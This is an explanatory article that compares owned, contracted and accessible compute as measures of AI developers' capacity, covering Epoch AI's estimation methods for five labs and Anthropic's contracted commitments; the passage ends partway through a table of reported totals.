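# Owned, contracted and accessible compute: which figure measures an AI developer's capability, and which should anchor governance

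## Owned, contracted and accessible compute: the basic terms

Compute is the computing capacity of specialised AI chips, which companies use to train AI models, run experiments and serve users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review that governments commissioned from independent experts, lists compute, algorithms and data as the three inputs behind progress in the most advanced models. Forecasters, investors and officials therefore often rank AI developers by how much compute they have, but the ranking depends a great deal on whether that means compute they own, have contracted for or can access.

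Google and OpenAI show how much the compute a developer owns can differ from the compute it uses. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that at the end of 2025 Google, the world's largest owner of AI chips, owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, owned almost none. Yet the two companies' labs were using compute on a similar scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the same date of 1.74 million H100-equivalents used by OpenAI and 1.58 million by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The 90% ranges overlap (1.25 to 2.19 million for OpenAI, 1.01 to 2.55 million for DeepMind), so DeepMind may have used more than OpenAI.

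The reason is that OpenAI rents its compute, while much of Google's fleet works for Google's cloud customers and its other products.

### Chips, operations and watts

An AI chip, also called an accelerator or a GPU, does simple arithmetic in enormous quantities. A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters. Running the model, known as inference, means multiplying the parameters with an input and adding up the results, many billions of times for each word of the answer. Training processes a huge body of text with the same arithmetic and adjusts the parameters a little after each batch to improve the model's predictions.

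One such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A count of FLOP measures work done, such as the total that went into training a model, while FLOP per second measures speed. The H100's rated peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that suits AI. At that speed, a single H100 would take about 1,600 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and 100,000 of them would take about six days. Real training runs take longer because chips do not sustain their peak speed and much training uses 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes half as fast.

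Developers use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI (2026) calculates H100e by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 has a peak speed of 1,299 trillion operations per second, about two-thirds that of an H100.

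This unit compares only the rated speeds of chips, which also differ in memory, how fast they move data and how stable their software is. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck. It can mislead for inference. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports, in a November 2026 finding, that capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

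Developers rarely publish chip counts, so outsiders often start from electricity. IT power is the peak electricity drawn by a data centre's computing equipment, without cooling and other overhead. A company that quotes "one gigawatt" may mean IT power or the draw of the whole site, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts at 1.1 to 1.7 times as much. The computing capacity that a given amount of power supports also depends on the type of chip. An H100 with its share of the server and network takes about 1,450 watts. Nvidia's newer GB200 takes about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e. A megawatt of IT power therefore supports roughly 690 H100e with H100s or 1,210 with GB200s. For the same reason, OpenAI's power capacity could triple in 2025 while its H100e, by Epoch AI's estimate, more than quadrupled.

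### Why more compute has produced better models

Researchers usually measure a language model's basic quality by its loss, a score for how badly it predicts text. Lower is better. As *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains, loss falls along a predictable curve, a power law, as developers increase the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the compute. Compute is proportional to the first two multiplied together, because the training data has to pass through all the parameters. Written in terms of compute alone, the relation is

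L ∝ C<sup>−κ</sup>

where L is the loss, C the training compute and κ a small positive exponent. If κ were 0.05, to take an illustrative value, ten times the compute would cut the loss by about 11%, and the next 11% would cost another factor of ten. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) stresses both sides of this: the returns diminish, and they are regular enough to make progress forecastable.

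Loss is not what users pay for, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns from raw text. However, Kaplan (2026) also points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage, which teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The scaling curve for pretraining therefore covers only part of what compute does.

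*Is there "Secret Sauce'' in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to a roughly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, and only modestly to better algorithms or techniques private to one developer. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the largest runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

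Algorithmic progress still weakens the link between training compute and capability. The same report puts efficiency gains at two to six times a year, so a fixed amount of compute produces a better model each year. The "Secret Sauce" paper finds that these gains have their largest effects below the frontier, where they reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, weakens the link further because the smaller model's total leaves out the compute used to train the larger one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) excludes distilled models from its analysis of compute and capability for this reason. A tenfold gap in training compute between two developers is therefore strong evidence about which has the more capable models, but a 20% gap is very weak evidence.

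### Renting and owning

A company with its own data centre owns the chips, runs the building and decides what work the chips do. When a developer rents instead, a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon usually buys the chips, installs them and keeps them powered and cooled, while the developer pays for capacity and decides whether to use it for training models, running experiments or serving customers. People in the industry speak of "buying" cloud capacity, but Epoch AI prefers "renting" because the customer owns neither the chips nor the data centre.

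OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, both work this way. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025 and added CoreWeave and SpaceX in 2026. Anthropic has fine-grained control over the machines it rents. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic uses its own software to allocate jobs among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips across several clouds.

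The roles can split in other ways. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic's partners will find the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity from them. According to The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips*, OpenAI, by contrast, has been in talks to place about 300 megawatts of chips of its own design in a data centre that it would lease from SB Energy, a company backed by SoftBank.

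A developer may also have no control over some of the chips that run its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude or to OpenAI's models through their own cloud services, on machines they run. The developer may earn money from this compute but be unable to move the chips to research. Epoch AI reckons that counting or excluding these machines changes its estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI by around 10 to 25%.

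Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, which belong to large technology companies, mostly use chips that their parent companies own, and they have to share them with other divisions. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders, including Anthropic, and serves Google's Gemini models to business customers. Meta also uses its chips to run large models that choose the posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside estimates from mid-2025 that Meta's AI chips were split about evenly between that work and frontier AI.

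Google's total of 5 million H100e is larger than DeepMind's 1.58 million because some of Google's chips were not yet running at the end of 2025, and DeepMind probably had a little under half of those that were. OpenAI's suppliers, by contrast, had already set aside the capacity it rented. OpenAI's access depends on contracts, while DeepMind's depends on Google's internal decisions, which can change. In 2026, SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, began renting part of its Colossus data centres to Anthropic, so SpaceX owns those chips but Anthropic uses them.

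### Four figures for one company

Marram, an invented developer, owns 30,000 H100e, of which 10,000 arrived last month and are still in their crates. It has also signed contracts with two cloud companies for 900,000 H100e. Of these, 300,000 are running today, and the cloud companies are due to deliver the other 600,000 over the next two years, partly in buildings that do not exist yet.

Marram uses 130,000 of its working H100e to serve customers. The remaining 190,000 are for research and training, but 80,000 of them are in small clusters at four distant sites. The other 110,000 share one campus with fast connections, and Marram's researchers need 30,000 of those for experiments. That leaves 80,000 on the campus to train the next big model.

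| Figure | What it counts | Marram's total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Owned compute | Chips that belong to the company, whoever uses them | 30,000 |
| Contracted compute | Capacity the developer has signed for, whether or not the supplier has delivered it | 900,000 |
| Accessible compute | Working capacity the developer can direct to its own research, training and inference now, whoever owns it | 320,000 |
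| Single-run compute | The part of accessible compute that the developer can put into one training run | 80,000 |

The largest of these numbers is thirty times the smallest, and each is a correct answer to the question of how much compute Marram has.

Owned compute includes chips not yet in use, because analysts mostly count a chip when its vendor records the sale. The chip can then take weeks or months to reach its first use, a delay known as the deployment lag. Ownership is also not always clear-cut. Outside investors hold part of some data centres through joint ventures, and lenders accept others as collateral, so Epoch AI attributes chips informally and advises against using its figures to value a company's assets. The count also depends on who owns the lab. If a search company with 2 million H100e bought Marram tomorrow and changed nothing else, anyone who credits a parent's chips to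 its lab would rank Marram among the largest developers, although its researchers would still have the same 320,000 H100e to work with.

Contracted compute includes both capacity a developer can use now and capacity it cannot yet train models on because the lease has not started. Analysts often know only the monetary value of contracted compute, which can far exceed the compute a developer owns. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports from the prospectus that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

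Accessible compute is closest to what people ordinarily mean by the compute a developer has to work with. Epoch AI calls it "compute use", where "use" means that the chips are available and working, so a rented chip that sits idle for an afternoon still counts.

Single-run compute is smaller still, because a developer also uses its chips for other work. Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, of which most went to research and development (R&D) and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

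A developer's single-run compute is a speed, and multiplying it by the length of the run gives the total FLOP used to train a model. If Marram ran its 80,000 H100e for ninety days at a third of their peak speed, the run would total about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Actual runs can be far smaller than a fleet would allow. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its frontier models have for the most part used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI's median estimate of Anthropic's accessible compute at the end of 2025 is 1.19 million H100e. A fleet that size could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about twelve hours at peak speed, or in a day and a half at a third of it.

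### Who needs which figure

Someone forecasting how good AI models will be in one or two years needs to know how much compute AI developers can use now and how much their suppliers will deliver. The *Compute Forecast* supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, models the owners of compute separately from the end users, who may rent or own it.

A competition authority worries that a company could refuse to supply a rival, or reserve so much capacity that a newcomer finds none for sale. Ownership matters most for the first concern and contracts for the second. A company that uses few of its own chips can still have great power over the companies that rent the rest.

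A safety regulator wants to know which developers could train a dangerous model, and whom to inspect or instruct if one of them does. Single-run compute is the figure most directly relevant to which developers could train such a model, but it is the hardest of the four for an outsider to find. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to see how labs allocate their compute. To know whom to inspect or instruct, the regulator must also look at ownership, because developers that rent compute train their models in data centres run by other companies.

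## How accessible compute is estimated

AI developers do not publish counts of the chips they can use, but some disclose figures that rise with the count, such as the power of their data centres or their cloud bills. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) uses such figures to estimate chip counts for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. All five are American, partly because Epoch AI's researchers know the US industry best.

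Every input is uncertain, so Epoch AI gives most of them a range. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value from each range, calculates the resulting chip count, and repeats this many times. The middle result is the median estimate, and the results between the 5th and 95th percentiles form the 90% interval. Several of the ranges are the researchers' own guesses, so if those guesses are poor, the true count could fall outside the interval more than 10% of the time.

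Epoch AI starts from power or spending to estimate the compute accessible to labs that rent. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, it starts from the parent company's chips and subtracts what the lab does not get.

### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its computing capacity year by year. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) gives it as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, was arguing that revenue follows compute, and did not specify whether the figures meant IT power or the power drawn by whole sites.

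Epoch AI assigns a 90% probability that the figure refers to IT power, because the industry usually quotes power that way and the other reading gives a surprisingly low total of just over 1 million H100e. In the remaining 10% of draws, the simulation divides the figure by the overhead for cooling and other equipment. It also allows for rounding of up to 50 megawatts either way and for errors in OpenAI's own total. The resulting median for the end of 2025 is 1,950 megawatts.

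Epoch AI then estimates which chips drew that power. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips, reportedly on contracts lasting several years, so Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI keeps its old chips and that each year's additions mirror what Nvidia sold that year. Suppose OpenAI added 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sold a million H100s drawing 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s drawing 1,000 watts each. The H100s would account for 60% of the power drawn by the chips Nvidia sold, so Epoch AI would credit OpenAI with 60 megawatts of H100s and 40 megawatts of A100s, or 40,000 chips of each kind. In its annual report, Nvidia attributes a meaningful amount of revenue to one "AI research and deployment company" that buys cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, which gives some support to the assumption that it rents mostly Nvidia chips.

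Deployment lag matters here because most chips that Nvidia sold in December were not yet running that month. Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters. Nvidia started selling its Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, around the end of 2024. With a longer lag, more of OpenAI's 2025 additions would be older Hopper chips such as the H100, which deliver less computing per watt.

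Finally, Epoch AI divides the power assigned to each kind of chip by the power one chip needs, including its share of the server and about 14% extra for networking and other equipment, and converts the resulting chip counts to H100e. This gives a median estimate of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, or about 890 H100e per megawatt, which is between the 690 of an all-H100 fleet and the 1,210 of an all-GB200 fleet. The same method gives 384,000 H100e for the end of 2024.

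The largest single uncertainty is still what "1.9 gigawatts" refers to. In Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, reading the figure as facility power lowers the estimate by up to about 30%.

### Checking the total against the cloud bill

Press reports of what developers spend on cloud computing allow a second estimate:

H100e = annual spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

The formula treats the developer as paying for all 8,760 hours in a year, whether or not the chips are in use. That suits a measure of accessible compute, which includes idle chips.

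When spending is growing, a year's total is lower than the annual rate at the end of that year. Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024 is estimated from spending because nobody had published its power capacity. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. If spending grew smoothly by that ratio, about 2.7-fold a year, the annual rate at the end of 2024 was roughly $4 billion. Epoch AI's median estimate is lower, at $3.58 billion, because it thinks growth was probably somewhat steeper during 2025.

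For the price, Epoch AI starts from one-year H100 rentals, which fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024. Anthropic probably paid less because it had long contracts and used cheaper Google and Amazon chips, so the median is $1.95 per H100e-hour. The sum is then

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e

with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

Epoch AI can estimate OpenAI's compute from both spending and power. Reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 implies 1.64 million H100e at the end of that year (1.14 to 2.41 million), close to the 1.74 million derived from power. The two estimates rest on different evidence, so their agreement supports both. They agree less closely for the end of 2024, when the spending estimate of 506,000 H100e is about 30% higher than the power estimate of 384,000. Epoch AI relies on the power estimate because OpenAI itself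 disclosed its capacity and because the spending method needs more assumptions.

Data on spending are now much better because Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing gives its costs for 2024 and 2025, which previously came from press reports. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports from the filing that compute took 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in that quarter at nearly $10 billion, a rate of close to $40 billion a year.

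Prices have become the harder part of the estimate. Typical cloud contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour in August 2025, according to surveys. Google has since agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, starting in October 2026, for 110,000 chips that Epoch AI presumes are equivalent to about 280,000 H100e. That is about $4.50 per H100e-hour. A budget of $40 billion a year would rent about 2.9 million H100e at $1.60 and about 1 million at $4.50. An outsider can no longer get a precise chip count from even an accurate figure for Anthropic's bill without knowing what it pays on each contract.

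### Anthropic's power, as OpenAI estimated it

Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 is based on a power figure from a competitor. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. OpenAI had an interest in looking well ahead. Quartz (2026) reported that both companies were pursuing possible stock market listings, and that Anthropic's share of US business spending on AI had risen to 40% while OpenAI's had fallen from 50% to 27%.

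Epoch AI allows for this by letting the true capacity range from about 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It then assumes that about half of the power ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, at 754 H100e per megawatt, and the rest ran Nvidia and Google chips, at 977. The blend averages 865 H100e per megawatt, so 1,377 megawatts of capacity equal 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the median only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the power capacity and little on the chip mix.

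Anthropic's cloud bill suggests a lower estimate. The company spent $6.8 billion in 2025, about 42% of what OpenAI spent. If it had paid the same price per H100e-hour as OpenAI and its spending had grown along the same curve, it would have had only about 0.7 million H100e at the end of the year, below the bottom of the interval.

The chips at known sites make such a low figure hard to believe. Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon supplies to Anthropic, includes a campus in Indiana where about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, were running by the end of 2025. A Mississippi site with about 200,000 H100e probably served Anthropic too. Anthropic also rented large numbers of Nvidia and Google chips. Anthropic's bill may look small because its capacity arrived late in the year or because Trainium2 is cheap to rent. The site evidence is the most persuasive of the three because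 it doesn't depend on OpenAI or on guesses about prices.

Site estimates can also go wrong. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the total number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to about 1.4 million, according to the *Changelog* for its chip data. It had inferred the total from Project Rainier, and switched to figures Amazon had disclosed.

### Subtracting from the parent's fleet

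Google publishes neither DeepMind's power nor a rental bill for it, because the lab uses its parent's machines. Epoch AI therefore starts from everything Google owns and narrows it down:

4.98 million owned × 0.69 operational × 0.46 allocated to DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million H100e

The 4.98 million consists of about 3.73 million H100e of Google's own TPU chips and 1.23 million of Nvidia chips. (The medians do not add up exactly because each comes from its own set of random draws.)

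Only 69% of the fleet counts as running because chips take time to deploy. Vendors often deliver them to a company that still has to build them into servers, which then have to be installed. The cloud company CoreWeave said in 2025 that it took about three months to go from delivery to revenue, and later that it had cut this to weeks. Google's fleet was growing so fast that chips from the latest quarter or two made up a large part of it, so even a short lag excludes many chips. The share running could be between 55% and 88%.

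DeepMind's 46% is the least certain number in the calculation. It combines two halves of Google's computing:

0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46

The first 0.50 is the cloud business's share. It comes from Google's chief financial officer, who did not make clear whether the split was measured in power, money or computing speed. Epoch AI credits DeepMind with 35% of this cloud half, for Gemini's business customers, and 57% of the half that Google uses internally.

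Google has published neither of those percentages, so Epoch AI infers them from indirect evidence. It ranks Google third in selling AI to businesses, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic probably used under 1 million H100e to serve all its customers, so Gemini's business users probably needed less than that, out of around 2 million H100e in the cloud half of Google's compute. For the internal share, one clue is the expense that Alphabet, Google's parent, reports as "Alphabet-level activities", which is mostly shared AI research. It came to $16.76 billion in 2025, compared with $19 billion for all of OpenAI's research and development. Google also gets more chips per dollar because it designs its own and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that an H100e-hour may cost Google less than $1.

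Other evidence on DeepMind's share is mixed. Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's, which uses many of Meta's AI chips, and this suggests a smaller share for DeepMind. But the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that training at DeepMind alone used about 40% of all Google's compute. If that is right, adding DeepMind's consumer products leaves almost nothing in the internal half for Google's search, maps and advertising systems. Epoch AI concludes that DeepMind's share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds, which is the main reason the lab's interval is so wide.

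The calculation for Meta is similar:

2.31 million owned × 0.74 operational × 0.52 allocated to the lab ≈ 0.89 million H100e

Meta's fleet is about four-fifths Nvidia chips and one-fifth AMD chips. The 52% share is based on loose evidence. Early in 2025, Meta expected most of that year's capital spending to go to its core business, including recommendation systems, rather than to generative AI. It then spent heavily on recruiting AI researchers and promised the new lab industry-leading compute. SemiAnalysis estimates that roughly half of the chips Meta added in 2025 went to the lab. Epoch AI admits that its range of 33% to 80% is "vibe-sy".

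Meta also rented some capacity, which can be estimated with the spending formula. It had signed several large cloud contracts by the end of 2025, but few had started. Outsiders can infer this from accounts such as CoreWeave's. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had revenue of about $2 billion. Its two largest customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, accounted for 65% of that, and no other customer accounted for more than 10%. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most about $800 million a year, roughly a third of the full rate of its contract. Epoch AI gives a 25% chance that none of Meta's rented capacity was running at the end of 2025. Its median estimate of Meta's rental spending is $1.06 billion a year, which at $1.34 per H100e-hour is about 90,000 H100e. The full simulation gives a median of 996,000 H100e for the lab.

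SpaceXAI was the simplest developer to estimate in 2025, because almost all its chips were in two data centre complexes in Memphis, Tennessee, and SpaceX has disclosed a good deal about them. Colossus 1 had 276,000 H100e and the first phase of Colossus 2 had 278,000. Epoch AI adds about 61,000 H100e for other sites and cloud rentals, and allows for a one-in-three chance that part of the next phase was already running.

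### Which rankings hold up

| Lab | Accessible compute, end 2024 (H100e) | Accessible compute, end 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval, end 2025 | Chips the lab or its parent owned, end 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Almost none |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 4.98 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Almost none |
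| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.31 million |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | About 0.55 million |

The SpaceXAI figures for 2025 come from Epoch AI's method document. In its launch announcement, Epoch AI gave a slightly lower estimate of 615,000 (551,000 to 700,000).

Most of the intervals overlap, but some comparisons are much more certain than others. A rough calculation can treat the estimates as independent and fit a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a ratio scale) to each interval. Under these assumptions, the chance that OpenAI had more compute than DeepMind is only about 60%, but the chance that it had more than Anthropic is about 90%, and more than Meta's lab about 95%. SpaceXAI almost certainly had less than Anthropic and very probably less than Meta's lab. The order in the middle is also uncertain, with about an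 80% chance that DeepMind was ahead of Anthropic and about a 70% chance that Anthropic was ahead of Meta's lab.

Epoch AI goes further on one of these, describing Anthropic as "almost certainly well behind OpenAI" in 2025. It bases this on evidence not included in the two intervals, such as OpenAI having raised about 50% more money. The independence assumption is also imperfect, because any TPUs that Google rented to Anthropic were not available to DeepMind. If Epoch AI misjudged how many were rented, it probably underestimated one lab's compute and overestimated the other's.

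These estimates are for a single date and become outdated quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. SpaceXAI had around 1.1 million H100e by mid-2026, even after SpaceX rented one of its data centres to Anthropic. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, so the gap between them has probably narrowed.

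### Rated speed and useful work

All five estimates are in H100e, a unit that can mislead for inference because it ignores memory and the links between chips. A chip serving a large model has to fetch parameters from memory repeatedly as it generates an answer, and exchange partial results with other chips that hold the rest of the model. If memory or the links are slow, the arithmetic units sit idle. A chip with twice the peak speed may then be no faster, while one with better memory and links may be far faster than expected from its H100e rating.

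SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 chips in one rack, achieved up to 55 times the inference performance of the H100, though each of those chips counts as only about 2.5 H100e. The advantage is much smaller on many tasks, but it is large enough to matter for any fleet that serves many users. OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users in 2025.

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which compares hardware on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second, according to its *Our latest work*. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines this index with chip sales to estimate the growth in agentic inference capacity. Epoch AI's September estimates for the five labs use only peak speed. OpenAI's fleet, which has many Blackwell racks, may therefore have a larger lead in serving customers over Anthropic's,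 which is half Trainium2, than the table shows.

### Models served on a partner's cloud

A measure of commercial scale should include the machines on which cloud partners run a developer's models, but a strict count of accessible compute should leave out any that the developer cannot reassign to research.

Epoch AI follows each company's accounts, which the two companies keep differently. Until 2026, OpenAI booked only its 20% share of the revenue from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models and did not pay for the chips that ran them, so Epoch AI leaves those chips out. Including them might have raised OpenAI's total by up to about 25%, and Epoch AI's earlier analysis gave 50% as an upper bound. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of that revenue.

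Anthropic books all the revenue from partners' sales of Claude, pays for the compute, and gives the partners a cut, so its 1.19 million H100e probably include the partners' machines that run Claude. Epoch AI estimates the number of these machines from the size of the cut. Anthropic reportedly paid partners $360 million in 2025, about half of its gross margin on those sales. If that margin was between 40% and 80%, the payments were 20% to 40% of the revenue, which implies that partners sold roughly $1 billion of Claude. That was 20% to 25% of Anthropic's inference revenue. Since most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training, the partners' machines made up about 10% of its total.

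The published comparison therefore counts partner-run machines for Anthropic but not for OpenAI, which raises Anthropic's compute relative to OpenAI's. It puts Anthropic's compute at about 68% of OpenAI's at the end of 2025. The ratio falls to about 61% if these machines are excluded for both companies, and to about 55% if they are included for both, using the 25% figure for OpenAI.

The adjustment for Anthropic has probably grown since then. OpenAI estimated that under its own accounting rules, Anthropic's annualised revenue in early 2026 would have been about $8 billion lower, out of $30 billion. Epoch AI infers from this that OpenAI thought sales through partners made up somewhat more than a quarter of the revenue Anthropic booked.

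## What contracted compute says about future capacity

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 count chips that were already working. To judge what a developer will have in 2027 or 2030, outsiders rely mostly on its contracts, in which the developer promises to pay and a supplier promises to deliver. Either promise can be conditional, and the supplier may not yet have a building for the chips. Anthropic's contracts are the best documented, because the company had to describe its obligations to investors before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

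### From signature to working chips

A supplier that signs a large contract usually has to find a site, secure electricity and put up a building before it can install servers. It also has to buy the chips, and it borrows much of the money. As Global Data Center Hub points out, the customer's promise to pay makes that borrowing possible. When the first hall is ready, the supplier installs the servers and hands over a block of capacity, called a tranche, and the customer starts paying for it. The other tranches follow over months or years.

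*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky among the deals behind Anthropic's capacity. The data-centre company TeraWulf recorded the lease in a July 2026 filing and will deliver the capacity across 2027 and 2028. The lease therefore adds nothing to accessible compute for at least several months after the filing, and adds its full amount only after a year and a half or more.

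The agreements behind a single cluster also differ in length. Some of Anthropic's power deals last 20 years, while its chip leases last five, so part of what it owes for the 2040s will pay for electricity to run chips that have not been designed yet.

A payment schedule is only a rough guide to when capacity arrives. Payment usually follows delivery. SpaceX's contract with Google, for example, charges the full rate only from October 2026, after a September delivery date. If SpaceX missed that date, Google could terminate the contract or take fewer chips at a lower fee, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors). But a developer can also borrow to delay payment until long after the chips are running. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes of up to $42 billion through which the chip company Broadcom funds the rent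 on Anthropic's chips. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so a dollar of rent deferred for five years would grow to about $1.54.

### Take-or-pay and the ways out

A take-or-pay term requires the customer to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon do this through a "true-up", a payment that covers any shortfall against an agreed minimum. If Anthropic bought only $90 billion of computing from Google over the whole term, it would owe another $31.3 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out the terms of the three big cloud contracts as they stood in early November. The table adds three suppliers whose contracts are easier to end.

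| Supplier | Amount | Term | How the contract can end or shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall against the minimum |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a material breach and does not remedy it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Microsoft's breach, or tranche by tranche for capacity it has not delivered |
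| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, after a first period in 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Several years | Depends on Nscale finding finance |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion of the commitment | Several years | Ends if Lambda does not secure a lease on its facility |

These minimums are strong evidence that Anthropic will pay, but much weaker evidence that the suppliers will deliver. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late. If Microsoft has promised any of those chips to Anthropic, a delay at a company Anthropic has no contract with could reduce the compute Anthropic receives.

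The minimums are also not a forecast of Anthropic's needs. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand falls short. When demand is higher, it buys more at short notice. In the third quarter of 2026, short-term commitments made up $5.0 billion of its $9.9 billion compute bill.

### The totals in Anthropic's filing

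To sell shares to the US public, a company files a registration statement, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and amends it until the sale. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October with the grand total of its commitments blank. Anthropic filled in the total on 2 November and raised it on 10 November in a second amendment, the *S-1/A-2*.

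Anthropic's latest total is $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The 2 November total was $895.4 billion and covered purchase commitments and leases signed up to and after 30 September, almost all for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

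Journalists had published much smaller totals in October. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, used a leaked draft. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, and Forlini both used the S-1 but reached different totals.

| Date and source | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October, Parekh | Up to $750 billion | Contracts in the draft, plus up to $150 billion still in negotiation |
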